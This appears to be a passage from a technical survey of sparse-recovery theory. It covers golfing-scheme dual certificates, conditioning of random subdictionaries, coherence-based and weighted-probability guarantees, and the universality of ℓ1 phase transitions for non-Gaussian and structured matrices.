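Two conditions on D make up for the error. The inverse of D_SᵀD_S must have norm at most 2, and for each inactive atom, the vector of its inner products with the active atoms must have length at most 1. Together these imply that any h with Dh = 0 satisfies ‖h_S‖ ≤ 2‖h_off‖₁, where h_off is the part of h outside S. Repeating the earlier calculation with the approximate certificate gives

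‖x + h‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ − ¼‖h_S‖ + ¾‖h_off‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ + ¼‖h_off‖₁,

so x is again the unique minimizer.

A natural first guess for v is DᵀD_S s. Its expected value is exactly s on the support and zero elsewhere, but Gross found that for matrices the corresponding guess converges slightly too slowly. The golfing construction divides the rows into batches and corrects the guess after each one. Let q be the current error, s − v_S, which starts at s. Batch i has m_i rows, which form a matrix D_i with active columns D_{i,S}. The next step adds

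(m/m_i) D_iᵀD_{i,S} q

to v. On the support this is close to q, so most of the error disappears. *Proof methods for robust low-rank matrix recovery* (2021) notes that if the rows were a complete orthonormal basis, a single step would remove all of it. The name comes from golf, where each stroke starts from wherever the ball has landed.

Every batch is new, so its rows are independent of the current error. The proof therefore only has to show that the batch behaves well for one fixed vector q, which requires far fewer rows than controlling all sparse vectors. If each step at least halves the error's length, that length falls from √k to at most 1/4 after about ½ log₂ k + 2 steps. Each step also adds entries outside the support in proportion to the current error's length, so these additions shrink quickly too.

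The batch sizes keep the total number of rows at order Bk log n. The first two batches have order Bk log n rows each and shrink the error by a factor of 2√(log n). Later batches need only order Bk rows and may fail with probability up to 1/3, so Candès and Plan draw about 3 log n of them and discard the failures. They did not try to optimize the constants. For n = 10,000, the first two batches alone need more than 6,000 rows for a single active atom, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the running example.

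With noise, the proof needs a weaker form of restricted isometry. The fixed support S, together with any r further atoms, must be well conditioned, where r can be smaller than k by several logarithmic factors. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because if an inactive atom is a combination of the active ones, we can add a suitable multiple of that relation to x and get another code that is at least as sparse. Candès and Plan's error bound is within a factor of order log² n of what restricted isometry would give, and it also covers codes with many small coefficients. They note that a stable guarantee for all codes would still need restricted isometry or something very close to it.

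### Which guarantee a use requires

If someone chooses a code after seeing D, that code needs a uniform guarantee. The adversary who activates the atoms closest to a given one chooses this way, although that attack defeats the least-squares certificate but not necessarily ℓ1 minimization. Non-adversarial choices can also depend on D, as when an engineer searches for signals with an unusual response in D or a procedure picks each code based on earlier results.

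If someone writes down a list of N codes before drawing D, a non-uniform guarantee is enough, because a union bound over the list multiplies the bound on the failure probability by only N. For 86 active atoms in the running example, Donoho and Tanner bound the failure probability of a given code by 10⁻¹⁵. A Gaussian dictionary therefore recovers all of a million such codes with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹.

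An endless stream of codes has no such bound, but its failure rate is still small if the source of the codes is independent of D. The share of codes on which D fails averages at most ε over the draw of D. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 100ε with probability at most 1 percent. The supports in the stream may follow any pattern, so a non-uniform guarantee over a random D does not require a model with uniformly random supports. Bandeira and colleagues note that such a model is hard to justify for natural images, whose large wavelet coefficients cluster along edges.

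Reusing one dictionary gives the same average failure rate as drawing a new one for each signal, but a code that fails with the reused dictionary will fail every time, as will every other code with the same support and signs. If a new dictionary is drawn each time, a code that fails once will probably succeed the next time.

### One fixed dictionary

A non-uniform theorem does not by itself guarantee anything about a particular matrix, because its probability is over the draw of D. It allows a dictionary to fail on every code with two or more active atoms, as long as such dictionaries are rare under the distribution. A uniform theorem has the same limitation, since it also allows a small set of bad dictionaries. Neither theorem applies to a dictionary fitted to data without a further argument that the fitted matrix behaves like a random draw.

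The certificate is still useful because the lemma holds for any matrix. Given D, a support and signs, we can solve a k by k system for the least-squares w and compute its inner product with every other atom. If all these inner products are below 1 in absolute value, ℓ1 minimization recovers every code with that support and those signs. If not, we can use a linear program to search for another w.

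Repeating the test on randomly drawn patterns estimates the failure rate of this dictionary. If 3,000 independent patterns all pass, the failure rate for that distribution of patterns is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The estimate does not rule out rare bad patterns, and it may be far off for codes that follow another distribution. Proving a small failure rate without sampling requires a theorem that assumes random supports and uses computable properties of D, such as its coherence.

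## Random supports in a fixed dictionary

In theorems about random supports, the dictionary is fixed and the k active atoms are chosen at random. These theorems require the dictionary to have low coherence and atoms spread evenly over all directions, and they hold for k up to order m/log n.

### Spikes and sinusoids

One example is a dictionary of n = 2,048 atoms for signals with m = 1,024 time points. Half of the atoms are spikes, each nonzero at a single time. The others are the complex sinusoids exp(2πijt/1,024)/32, where j is the frequency and t the time. Every spike has an inner product of absolute value 1/32 with every sinusoid, so μ = 1/32.

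A comb, the sum of 32 spikes with one at every 32nd time point, is also the sum of the 32 sinusoids whose frequencies are multiples of 32. Those sinusoids add up to 1 at every 32nd time point and cancel everywhere else. The comb therefore has two codes with 32 active atoms each, so uniqueness fails at k = 32.

Uniqueness does not fail any earlier. Tropp (2007), in *On the Linear Independence of Spikes and Sines*, gives a short proof of this result of Donoho and Stark. Let F hold the inner products between *a* spikes and *b* sinusoids. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of these atoms are 1 + ‖F‖ and 1 − ‖F‖, so the atoms are linearly dependent only if ‖F‖ = 1. But ‖F‖² is at most the sum of the squared entries, *ab*/1,024. Dependence therefore requires *ab* ≥ 1,024, which implies *a* + *b* ≥ 64. The spark is 64, so every code with up to 31 active atoms is unique. The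 general coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only up to 16 active atoms.

Of the about 5 × 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 32 spikes, only 32 are evenly spaced combs. These combs exist only because 32 divides 1,024. For the nearby prime 1,021, a theorem of Terence Tao implies that any set of 1,021 spikes and sinusoids is linearly independent. His proof is algebraic and gives no lower bound on the eigenvalues, so some of these sets may be nearly dependent.

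Candès and Romberg proved that an arbitrary set of spikes and a random set of sinusoids are almost always well conditioned, meaning that the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix stay away from zero. Their theorem covers up to about 0.28m/√(2 log m) atoms in total, or 76 for m = 1,024, compared with 63 in the worst case. The logarithm is necessary when one set is arbitrary, because of examples related to the comb. Tropp proved that if both sets are random, the total can be a fixed proportion of m, but he did not compute the proportion.

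### Most subdictionaries are well conditioned

For general dictionaries, the spectral norm ‖D‖ matters as well as coherence. It is the largest factor by which D stretches a vector. Its square is at least n/m, with equality for tight frames, and it grows when many atoms concentrate in the same few directions.

Tropp, in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, proved that for k random atoms from a tight frame with n ≥ 2m, the Gram matrix satisfies

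E‖D_SᵀD_S − I‖ ≤ C√(μ²k log(k + 1)),

provided that the right side is below 1. Here S is the random support, D_S holds its atoms, and C is about 12. Gershgorin's bound grows like μk, while this one grows like μ√k, apart from the logarithm. If μ is about 1/√m, most sets of order m/log m atoms are well conditioned.

For a Gaussian dictionary, where μ² is about 4 log n/m, this bound reaches only order m/(log n)². Tropp (2008), in *Norms of random submatrices and sparse approximation*, removed the extra logarithm. If S contains each atom independently with probability k/n, then for q = 2 log n,

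(E‖D_SᵀD_S − I‖^q)^(1/q) ≤ C[μ log n + √(k‖D‖² log n/n)].

By Markov's inequality, the deviation exceeds e times the right side with probability at most 1/n². Almost all supports with k up to order m/log n are therefore well conditioned if μ is at most a small constant divided by log n and ‖D‖² is close to n/m. Lowering the coherence further does not raise this limit by more than a constant factor.

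Both conditions are needed. Tropp considers a dictionary made of two copies of the same orthonormal basis, for which ‖D‖² is only 2 but μ = 1. As in the birthday problem, a random support of 2√m atoms contains one duplicated pair on average, and a duplicated pair is linearly dependent.

Low coherence may also not be enough if the spectral norm is large. Suppose every atom in a dictionary with m = 1,000 and n = 10,000 contains the same unit vector u with coefficient √0.03, and is otherwise random. The coherence is about 0.2, only slightly higher than for a Gaussian dictionary, but ‖D‖² is at least 0.03n = 300. The Gram matrix of any k atoms then has an eigenvalue of at least 0.03k, which differs from 1 by more than 1 when k ≥ 67.

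### The proof

Let H = DᵀD − I, which has zeros on the diagonal and the inner products between different atoms off it. Let R be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each selected atom and a 0 for each other atom. The task is to bound ‖RHR‖.

**Decoupling.** The same random choices select both the rows and the columns of H, which makes the norm hard to analyze. To separate them, assign each atom to one of two groups by a coin flip. Two different atoms land in different groups with probability 1/2, so H is twice the average of the matrices that keep only the inner products between groups. By the triangle inequality, some division into groups therefore leaves at least half of the expected norm. In that division the rows come from one group and the columns from the other, so their selections are independent. Restoring the missing entries cannot lower the norm, and hence

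E‖RHR‖ ≤ 2E‖RHR′‖,

where R′ is an independent copy of R.

Take a fixed matrix B with columns b_j, keep each column with probability k/n, and let BR be the matrix of selected columns. Then ‖BR‖² is the norm of the sum of b_j b_jᵀ over the selected columns. The average of that sum is (k/n)BBᵀ, whose norm is (k/n)‖B‖². A lemma of Mark Rudelson bounds the random fluctuation around this average by β‖BR‖, where β is of order √(log n) times the length of the longest column. If E is the typical size of ‖BR‖, this gives E² ≤ βE + (k/n)‖B‖², so E ≤ √(k/n)‖B‖ + β.

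Tropp applies this bound to the columns of H and then to its rows. The result involves a term (k/n)‖H‖ and the length of the longest column of H before and after the random selection of rows. Each column of H holds the inner products of one atom with the others, so its length is below ‖D‖. A similar argument, with numbers in place of matrices, shows that its length after the selection is at most of order √(k/n)‖D‖ + μ√(log n). Multiplying by √(log n) gives the two terms of the theorem. The term (k/n)‖H‖ is smaller than these whenever the theorem's bound is below 1.

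The constants are poor. For μ = 1/√m, the explicit version in Tropp's first paper improves on Gershgorin's bound, by keeping the deviation below 1/2 for more atoms, only when m is above about ten million. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) states the later result with the condition μ ≤ 1/(240 log n), which is 0.00045 for n = 10,000. No dictionary of 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions meets this condition, because the Welch bound requires its coherence to be at least 0.03.

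### From conditioning to uniqueness

A code with a well-conditioned support may still not be unique, because another support could give the same signal. Tropp proves that if the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S are at least 1/2, μ²k is below 1/2, and the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one no other code with at most k active atoms gives that signal.

Let d_j be an atom outside S. Its inner products with the k atoms in S form a vector of length at most μ√k. The projection of d_j onto the span of S has length at most μ√(2k), which is below 1. So d_j does not lie in the span of S, and any other support of at most k atoms spans a different subspace or one of lower dimension. The rest of the proof is the same as for full-spark dictionaries.

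In the dictionary of spikes and sinusoids, μ²k stays below 1/2 up to k = 511. The conditions hold even for the 32 spikes of the comb, which are orthonormal. A code on those spikes is therefore unique for almost every choice of coefficients, though equal coefficients are among the exceptions.

### Random signs and ℓ1 recovery

For ℓ1 minimization, Tropp assumes random signs for the coefficients but allows arbitrary magnitudes. He uses the least-squares dual certificate w, whose inner product with every inactive atom must be below 1 in absolute value.

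On the comb, w is the signed sum of the 32 spikes, so its inner product with a sinusoid is an average of 32 numbers of absolute value 1. This average has absolute value below 1 unless all the numbers are equal. For real coefficients, they can all be equal for only four sign patterns: all positive, all negative and the two alternating patterns. ℓ1 minimization therefore recovers every code with one of the other 2³² − 4 patterns, so with random signs it fails about once in a billion draws. For the four exceptional patterns, the code on the spikes has the same ℓ1 norm as some codes that use sinusoids.

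In general, ⟨w, d_j⟩ is the sum of the signs on S weighted by the entries of (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀd_j. For a well-conditioned support this vector has length at most 2μ√k. Hoeffding's inequality, or its complex counterpart, bounds the probability that the sum reaches 1 by 2exp(−1/(8μ²k)). A union bound over at most n inactive atoms then shows that ℓ1 minimization fails with probability at most 2δ if

8μ²k log(n/δ) ≤ 1.

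The factor μ√k comes from assuming that an inactive atom overlaps equally with every active atom. In the 2008 paper, Tropp replaces it with the maximum length of D_Sᵀd_j over the inactive atoms d_j. For random supports, this maximum is at most of order μ√(log n) + √(k/n)‖D‖. Under the same conditions on μ and ‖D‖ as before, k can then be as large as order m/log n.

With noise, ℓ1 methods give up exact agreement with the signal. The Lasso minimizes

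½‖y − Dx′‖² + λσ‖x′‖₁

over all codes x′, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, take λ = 2√(2 log n) and assume random supports and signs, μ of order 1/log n at most, and k at most of order n/(‖D‖² log n). With high probability, the squared error in the estimated signal Dx is then at most about 93 kσ² log n. A least-squares fit by someone who knew the support would have an expected squared error of kσ².

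The Lasso also finds the exact support and signs if every active coefficient exceeds 8σ√(2 log n) in absolute value, which is 34σ for n = 10,000. Candès and Plan note that slightly stronger conditions and a smaller λ lower this threshold to nearly σ√(2 log n), or 4.3σ. Once the support is known, a least-squares fit on it removes the log n factor from the error. None of these results covers all codes, and Candès and Plan construct a low-coherence dictionary and a code for which the Lasso performs badly.

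### Randomizing only part of the support

The comb uses a special set of spikes and a matching set of sinusoids. Randomizing one of the two sets is enough to break the match. For two orthonormal bases, Tropp takes a arbitrary atoms from the first and b random atoms from the second. The expected deviation of their Gram matrix from the identity is at most

C√(μ²a log(min(a, b) + 1)) + √(b/m).

If μ = 1/√m, the arbitrary part can have order m/log m atoms and the random part a fixed proportion of m.

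Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei (2011), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets*, extend this from two bases to two general dictionaries joined together. They show that randomizing the support over only one part of the combined dictionary can be enough, and they give conditions that determine which part.

They also improve the guarantee that holds for every code. If each of the two parts has coherence b and the combined dictionary has coherence μ, every k-sparse code is unique when k < (1 + b)/(μ + b). For μ = 0.1 and b = 0.01, this allows 9 active atoms, while the general bound allows 5. The gain is at most a factor of two, so this guarantee still only covers k up to order √m.

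### Average coherence

Random signs are a poor model for coefficients that are always positive. Suppose the k coefficients on the support S all equal 1. The active atoms then contribute Σ_{i∈S}⟨d_i, d_j⟩ to the signal's inner product with an inactive atom d_j. Over random supports, this sum averages k times the mean inner product of d_j with the other atoms. If that mean is not close to zero, the contributions accumulate instead of canceling.

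The average coherence ν is the largest such mean in absolute value:

ν = max over j of |Σ_{i≠j} ⟨d_i, d_j⟩|/(n − 1).

Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011), in *Two are better than one*, compare ν with μ/√m. If ν ≤ μ/√m, the systematic part of the sum is at most kμ/√m. When k < m, this is smaller than μ√k, the scale of the bound on the random part, so a random support can replace random signs.

One of their examples has 256 atoms in 16 dimensions and μ = 1/2. The atoms sum to a multiple of one coordinate vector, and each atom has inner product 16 with that sum. Subtracting 1 for the atom's inner product with itself leaves 15, so ν = 15/255 = 1/17, which is below the limit μ/√m = 1/8. If the atoms of a dictionary sum to zero, ν is 1/(n − 1), the value that *Low-Coherence Frames from Group Fourier Matrices* (2015) finds for a family of frames built from groups. *On block coherence of frames* (2013)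 lists a Gabor frame with μ = 1/√m and ν = 1/(m + 1), just below the limit, which is 1/m for this frame.

The earlier dictionary whose atoms share the vector u fails this test. Its average coherence is about 0.03, while μ/√m is about 0.006.

### Unequal probabilities

In real data, some atoms are active far more often than others. In *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, Ruetz and Schnass (2020) counted how often each Haar wavelet had a large coefficient in the 64 by 64 patches of a photograph. Large wavelets did so much more often than small ones.

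Their model includes atom i with its own probability p_i, independently of the others, and the probabilities add up to k. A second version keeps only the supports with exactly k atoms. Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries √p_i. Two weighted quantities take over the role of ‖D‖:

- the largest weighted row, ρ = max over i of Σ_{j≠i} p_j⟨d_i, d_j⟩²;
- the norm ‖WHW‖ of the matrix with entries √(p_i p_j)⟨d_i, d_j⟩ off the diagonal.

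The sum in ρ is the expected squared length of the vector of inner products between atom i and the active atoms. An atom that is often active therefore needs smaller inner products with the others than a rare one does. For r ≥ 2e²‖WHW‖, their theorem states that

P(‖D_SᵀD_S − I‖ ≥ r) ≤ 216n exp(−min(r²/(4e²ρ), r/(2μ))).

When the probabilities are equal and the dictionary is a tight frame, ρ = k(1/m − 1/n), so k can again be of order m/log n. The theorem also allows p_i = 1, so some atoms can be active in every signal.

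Fixing the support size at k, instead of selecting atoms independently, at most doubles the failure probability. Adding atoms to a support never brings its Gram matrix closer to the identity, and Ruetz and Schnass prove that larger supports in this model are at least as likely to fail. Independent selection gives at least k atoms with probability at least 1/2, so its failure probability is at least half of that for exactly k atoms.

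An experiment compared two ways of taking 512 frequency measurements of 1,000 image patches, sampling frequencies uniformly or favoring certain ones.

| Sampling | μ | √ρ | ‖WHW‖ | Mean squared error of ℓ1 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.89 | 3.80 | 2.80 | 0.18 |
| Variable density | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

The second design had slightly higher coherence but one third of the error, as the weighted quantities suggested. This is evidence that these quantities are useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't test the guarantee, because neither design satisfies the theorem's hypotheses.

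### How much dependence the proofs allow

In the model of Ruetz and Schnass, the only dependence between atoms comes from fixing how many are active. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) studies another kind of dependence, in which whole blocks of atoms become active together but the blocks are chosen at random.

Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, allows atoms to exclude one another. The model draws atoms independently and rejects every support that contains a pair with an inner product above a cutoff μ₀ in absolute value. For equal probabilities k/n and r ≥ 6k‖D‖²/n, the accepted supports satisfy

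P(‖D_SᵀD_S − I‖ > r) ≤ 54n exp(−min(r/(6μ₀), nr²/(36k‖D‖²))).

The cutoff μ₀ replaces the dictionary's coherence, which can be close to 1, as it is for large wavelet dictionaries. If ‖D‖² is of order n/m and μ₀ is at most a small constant divided by log n, then supports whose expected size before rejection is of order m/log n are again almost always well conditioned.

For example, if a dictionary consists of two copies of an orthonormal basis in 1,024 dimensions, and each of its 2,048 atoms is active with probability 100/2,048, only about 9 percent of supports contain no duplicated pair. Those supports still have about 95 atoms on average, and the atoms in each are orthonormal.

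In the proof, Schnass considers the atoms one at a time. Given the earlier decisions, the next atom enters an accepted support with probability at most p_i, its original probability, because the rejection rule can only exclude atoms. This bound lets Schnass use a concentration inequality for matrix martingales, which are sums of random matrices where each new term has mean zero given the previous ones. The argument does not extend to atoms that tend to be active together, since one active atom could then raise the probability of another above p_i.

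### Conditions that can be computed

The conditions here are practical to check because they involve only pairs of atoms and the norms of whole matrices, whereas testing restricted isometry is NP-hard. For 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, computing all the inner products takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, and standard iterative methods can compute the norms.

The table applies the checks to a Gaussian dictionary of this size with k = 10 and equal probabilities. The limits for μ, ρ and ‖WHW‖ come from a theorem of Ruetz and Schnass that guarantees ℓ1 recovery with 99 percent probability when the signs are random.

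| Quantity | What it detects | Gaussian dictionary | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | A pair of nearly parallel atoms | 0.18 | at most 0.013 |
| ‖D‖² | Many atoms crowded into a few directions | 17.3 | close to n/m = 10 |
| ν | Overlaps that mostly share one sign | 0.0013 | at most μ/√m = 0.0057 |
| ρ | An atom that overlaps too much with frequently active ones | 0.0105 | at most 0.00044 |
| ‖WHW‖ | Frequently active atoms crowded into a few directions | 0.016 | at most 0.034 |

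The dictionary fails the tests for μ and ρ by wide margins, but ℓ1 minimization still recovers nearly all codes with up to about 189 active atoms, so failing these tests does not show that recovery will fail. With a million dimensions and ten million atoms, a Gaussian dictionary passes the tests for up to about 320 active atoms. At that size, the coherence guarantee covers every code with up to about 65 active atoms, and the restricted isometry guarantee covers every code with up to about 1,700. The restricted isometry figure assumes that the dictionary was drawn from a Gaussian distribution, whereas the tests also apply to a dictionary of unknown origin.

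The probabilities p_i, the signs and any dependence between atoms are properties of the codes, so no calculation on D alone can verify them. Estimating them requires a sample of codes.

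## Whether non-Gaussian matrices follow the same phase transition

The weak threshold of about 189 active atoms in the running example comes from theorems about Gaussian dictionaries. In experiments, many other matrices have the same threshold once they are large. Proofs exist for matrices with independent entries, but the theory for structured matrices is incomplete. A matrix's strong threshold can be far below the Gaussian strong threshold even when random codes follow the Gaussian curve.

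### Three million linear programs

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, compared eight kinds of random matrix with Gaussian ones. Five have independent entries: one uses 0 and 1, one uses ±1, and three use −1, 0 and 1, with 33, 60 or 90 percent of the entries zero. Two consist of randomly chosen rows, one from a discrete cosine matrix and the other from a Hadamard matrix. The last kind, called expanders, has a small fixed number of ones in each column and zeros elsewhere.

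Most tests used 200, 400 or 1,600 atoms, and the Hadamard tests used 256 or 512. Each setting had 200 trials, or 1,000 for the Gaussian baseline. Supports were random, and coefficients were drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], or from [0, 1] for nonnegative codes. A trial succeeded if ℓ1 minimization recovered the code to six digits of accuracy. The study covered 16,984 settings and 2,948,000 linear programs, which took 6.8 years of processor time to solve.

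For Gaussian matrices with m and n fixed, the success rate falls as k grows, and the upper tail of a normal distribution fits the decline well:

success rate ≈ P(g > (k/m − ρ)/w),

where g is a standard Gaussian, ρ is the value of k/m at which half the trials succeed, and w is the width of the transition. A logistic curve fits about equally well. The width was about 0.65/√n, and at n = 1,600 ρ was within 0.002 of the theoretical threshold. In the running example this width would be about 6.5 active atoms, close to the 8 that intrinsic volumes give.

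In a plot of the half-success points, all eight kinds of matrix lie on the Gaussian curve at the largest size tested. Donoho and Tanner also made a more sensitive statistical comparison, dividing the difference between the Gaussian and non-Gaussian success rates in each setting by its standard error. Most of these scores were between −2 and 2, but their averages drifted with m/n by more than chance would explain, so the agreement is not exact at finite size. The drift shrank like 1/√n, and allowing for a permanent difference did not improve the fit. The data are therefore consistent with agreement in the limit, though they cannot exclude a lasting difference too small to detect.

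The expanders and the matrices with 90 percent zeros departed most from the curve. With 200 atoms and few dimensions, their half-success points were about one transition width too low. One cause is that some atoms can be entirely zero, and no method can recover their coefficients. In 20 dimensions, a column whose entries are zero with probability 0.9 is entirely zero with probability 0.12, so about 24 of the 200 atoms are zero. With 160 dimensions and 1,600 atoms, the expected number of zero atoms is below 0.0001, and most of the discrepancy is gone.

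Monajemi, Jafarpour, Gavish, Donoho and co-authors (2013) tested deterministic matrices, so only the codes were random. Several matched the Gaussian transition. In *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022) list the examples, which include spikes with sinusoids, Paley frames and frames built from linear chirps.

### Independent entries, by message passing

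Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012), in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*, gave the first proof that a broad class of non-Gaussian matrices follows the Gaussian phase transition. As the matrix grows with m/n fixed, the share of support and sign patterns that ℓ1 minimization recovers drops from one to zero at the Gaussian weak threshold. The proof requires independent entries with mean zero, equal variance and sub-Gaussian tails. Each entry must also contain a Gaussian component, which can be arbitrarily small but rules out entries of exactly ±1. Bayati and colleagues regard this last condition as an artifact of the proof.

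The proof analyzes approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm. Each step adds to the current estimate the inner products of the atoms with the unexplained part of the signal. It then moves every coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, setting those smaller than that amount to zero. A correction based on the previous step cancels the dependence that builds up from reusing the same matrix.

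With that correction, the error in each coefficient before shrinking behaves like Gaussian noise with some standard deviation σ. Let the amount of shrinking be τσ, and suppose the active coefficients are much larger than σ. An active coefficient then has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + τ²), and an inactive one σ²E[(|g| − τ)₊²]. The noise variance at the next step is the total squared error divided by m, so the noise shrinks if

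k(1 + τ²) + (n − k)E[(|g| − τ)₊²] < m.

Minimizing the left side over τ gives the statistical dimension, so the algorithm works up to the same 189 active atoms in the running example.

To show that the distribution of the entries does not matter, Bayati and colleagues replace the shrinking step with polynomials and write the estimates as sums of products of matrix entries. A product that contains some entry exactly once averages to zero. Most of the remaining contribution comes from products in which each entry appears exactly twice, and their averages depend only on the variance.

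### Independent entries, by replacement

*Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (Oymak and Tropp, 2015) removed the need for a Gaussian component and for light tails. The matrix entries must be independent and symmetric about zero, with equal variance and a bounded moment of some order above 4. These conditions allow entries of ±1, matrices with a fixed proportion of nonzero entries, and some heavy-tailed distributions. The theorem applies to any single code fixed before the matrix is drawn, with arbitrary support and signs, when k is proportional to n. For large n, the probability of ℓ1 recovery drops from nearly one to nearly zero at the Gaussian weak threshold.

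ℓ1 minimization succeeds when D maps no unit vector z in the descent cone to zero, so the proof studies the smallest length ‖Dz‖ over these vectors. It uses Lindeberg's method, best known from the central limit theorem, which replaces the entries of D with Gaussian ones step by step. If each entry has only a small effect, matching the mean and variance keeps the expected minimum nearly constant.

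However, for vectors z with most of their length on a few coordinates, a few columns of D can have a large effect. Oymak and Tropp therefore group the vectors by which coordinates are large. Within each group, they replace only the columns for the other coordinates and show that the few remaining original columns hardly change the minimum. They then use a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes to find the minimum. To prove failure on the other side of the threshold, they apply the same replacement to a dual problem.

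The largest value of ‖Dz‖ can depend on the distribution of the entries even when the smallest does not. This is one reason restricted isometry constants, which bound both, differ between Gaussian matrices and other matrices with the same weak threshold.

### Nearly deterministic matrices

Dudeja and colleagues start from a deterministic matrix J and flip the sign of each column at random. They require the norm of J to stay bounded and the eigenvalues of JᵀJ to approach a limiting distribution. For every fixed power r, the off-diagonal entries of (JᵀJ)^r must also be at most of order n^(−1/2+ε) for every ε > 0, and the diagonal entries must be equal up to the same error. This last condition, called delocalization, keeps the matrix from acting very differently on different coordinates. Two matrices that meet these conditions and have the same limiting eigenvalues should perform alike.

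For a tight frame with atoms of equal length, scaled so that JJᵀ is the identity, every power of JᵀJ equals JᵀJ, so delocalization only requires coherence close to order 1/√n. All real equiangular tight frames with a fixed ratio m/n meet this condition, as do spikes joined with a Hadamard matrix. Such frames are comparable with Gaussian dictionaries because making the rows of a Gaussian dictionary orthonormal does not change which codes produce the same signal.

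The theorem assumes that the coefficients are drawn independently from one distribution. It covers methods that minimize half the squared error in the signal plus a penalty on the coefficients. For an ℓ1 penalty, it shows that after any fixed number of steps of a standard algorithm, the estimates have the same limiting error for both matrices.

The theorem applies to the minimizer itself only if the penalty is strongly convex or the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ stays above a positive constant. It does not cover the ℓ1 solution for an overcomplete dictionary, because the ℓ1 penalty is not strongly convex and JᵀJ has zero eigenvalues whenever n exceeds m. It does cover the elastic net, which adds a multiple of the squared length to the ℓ1 penalty. In an experiment with about two million coefficients and a very small squared term, structured and random matrices with matching eigenvalues gave nearly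 identical errors. This result does not locate the ℓ1 transition, however, because average squared error can tend to zero without exact recovery.

The same conclusions hold for a fixed J without random column signs if the coefficients have a symmetric distribution, because flipping the sign of an atom has the same effect on the signal as flipping the sign of its coefficient.

Other structured matrices appear to follow similar rules, though this has not been proved. *Precise Analysis of Covariance Identifiability for Activity Detection in Grant-Free Random Access* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies nonnegative codes whose atoms contain all pairwise products of the entries of a short random vector. It predicts the transition by assuming a conjectured form of universality, and the prediction matched simulations with 5,000 atoms. When the short vectors came from a Hadamard matrix, many of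 the dictionary's rows were linearly dependent, and the prediction was accurate only with the dictionary's rank in place of its number of rows.

### The Lasso with dependent entries

Mesforush and Parhi (2026), in *Lasso Universality Under Linearly Dependent Covariates in the Sparse Regime*, study matrices of the form AZB, where Z has independent sub-Gaussian entries and the fixed matrices A and B introduce dependence among the rows and columns. The Lasso, which uses an ℓ1 penalty, has the same limiting squared error for these matrices as when Z is Gaussian.

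This August 2026 result applies to a fixed support with any signs, but it requires k/m to tend to zero, so it does not cover the phase transition. Under the paper's scaling, the sum of squared coefficients and the penalty λ also stay fixed. With independent matrix entries, the estimate approaches the true code with every coefficient moved toward zero by λ, so it is never exact. The active atoms must be well conditioned, and no inactive atom may overlap too much with the combination of active atoms that the Lasso leaves unexplained. If an active atom has a nonzero estimated coefficient, an inactive atom that exactly copies it violates this overlap condition.

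| Theorem | Matrix | Support and signs | Result for the ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayati and colleagues | Independent sub-Gaussian entries with a Gaussian component | Nearly all patterns | Weak threshold for exact recovery |
| Oymak and Tropp | Independent symmetric entries with a bounded moment above the fourth | Any one pattern fixed in advance | Weak threshold for exact recovery |
| Dudeja and colleagues | Delocalized matrix with random column signs | Independent coefficients from one distribution | Error after a fixed number of steps |
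| Mesforush and Parhi | Mixed rows and columns, limited overlap with active atoms | Any fixed pattern with k/m tending to zero | Squared error of the Lasso |

### Matrices that leave the curve

If every atom appears twice, part of any atom's coefficient can move to its copy without changing the signal or the ℓ1 norm. ℓ1 minimization therefore has no unique solution, even for one active atom, and randomizing the column signs does not restore uniqueness. The dictionary's entries are not independent, and delocalization also fails because the off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ for the copies are as large as the diagonal ones.

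Near-copies have a subtler effect. Suppose the 10,000 atoms in the running example form 5,000 pairs, with the same large inner product within each pair but otherwise Gaussian. This dictionary is GB, where G is Gaussian and B mixes the two columns of each pair. ℓ1 minimization succeeds if the null space of G meets the image of the descent cone under B only at zero, so the statistical dimension of that image gives the threshold. As the inner product approaches 1, the result depends on how the code uses the pairs:

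- With at most one active atom in each pair, the threshold is about 209 active atoms.
- If the active atoms come in complete pairs with equal signs, the threshold is about 367.
- If some pair has both atoms active with equal and opposite coefficients, recovery fails, because the two atoms nearly cancel and other atoms can produce the small remainder at lower cost.

In the last case, the two coefficients need not be equal in size, because recovery depends only on signs. Among random codes with 209 active atoms, about two in three contain a pair with opposite signs. With independent entries, by contrast, the threshold is the same for every pattern.

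A matrix can also have the right eigenvalues and still depart from the curve in both directions. Donoho and Tanner mention cyclic polytopes, which correspond to dictionaries built from the lowest Fourier frequencies. One such dictionary has an atom for each of 10,000 equally spaced points on a circle. Each atom contains a constant and the values of the sines and cosines of the first 499 frequencies at its point. With suitable scaling, this is a tight frame of equal-length atoms in 999 dimensions, but neighboring atoms have an inner product of 0.98, so delocalization fails. Its limit of 499 active atoms for nonnegative codes, described earlier, is above even the Gaussian weak threshold.

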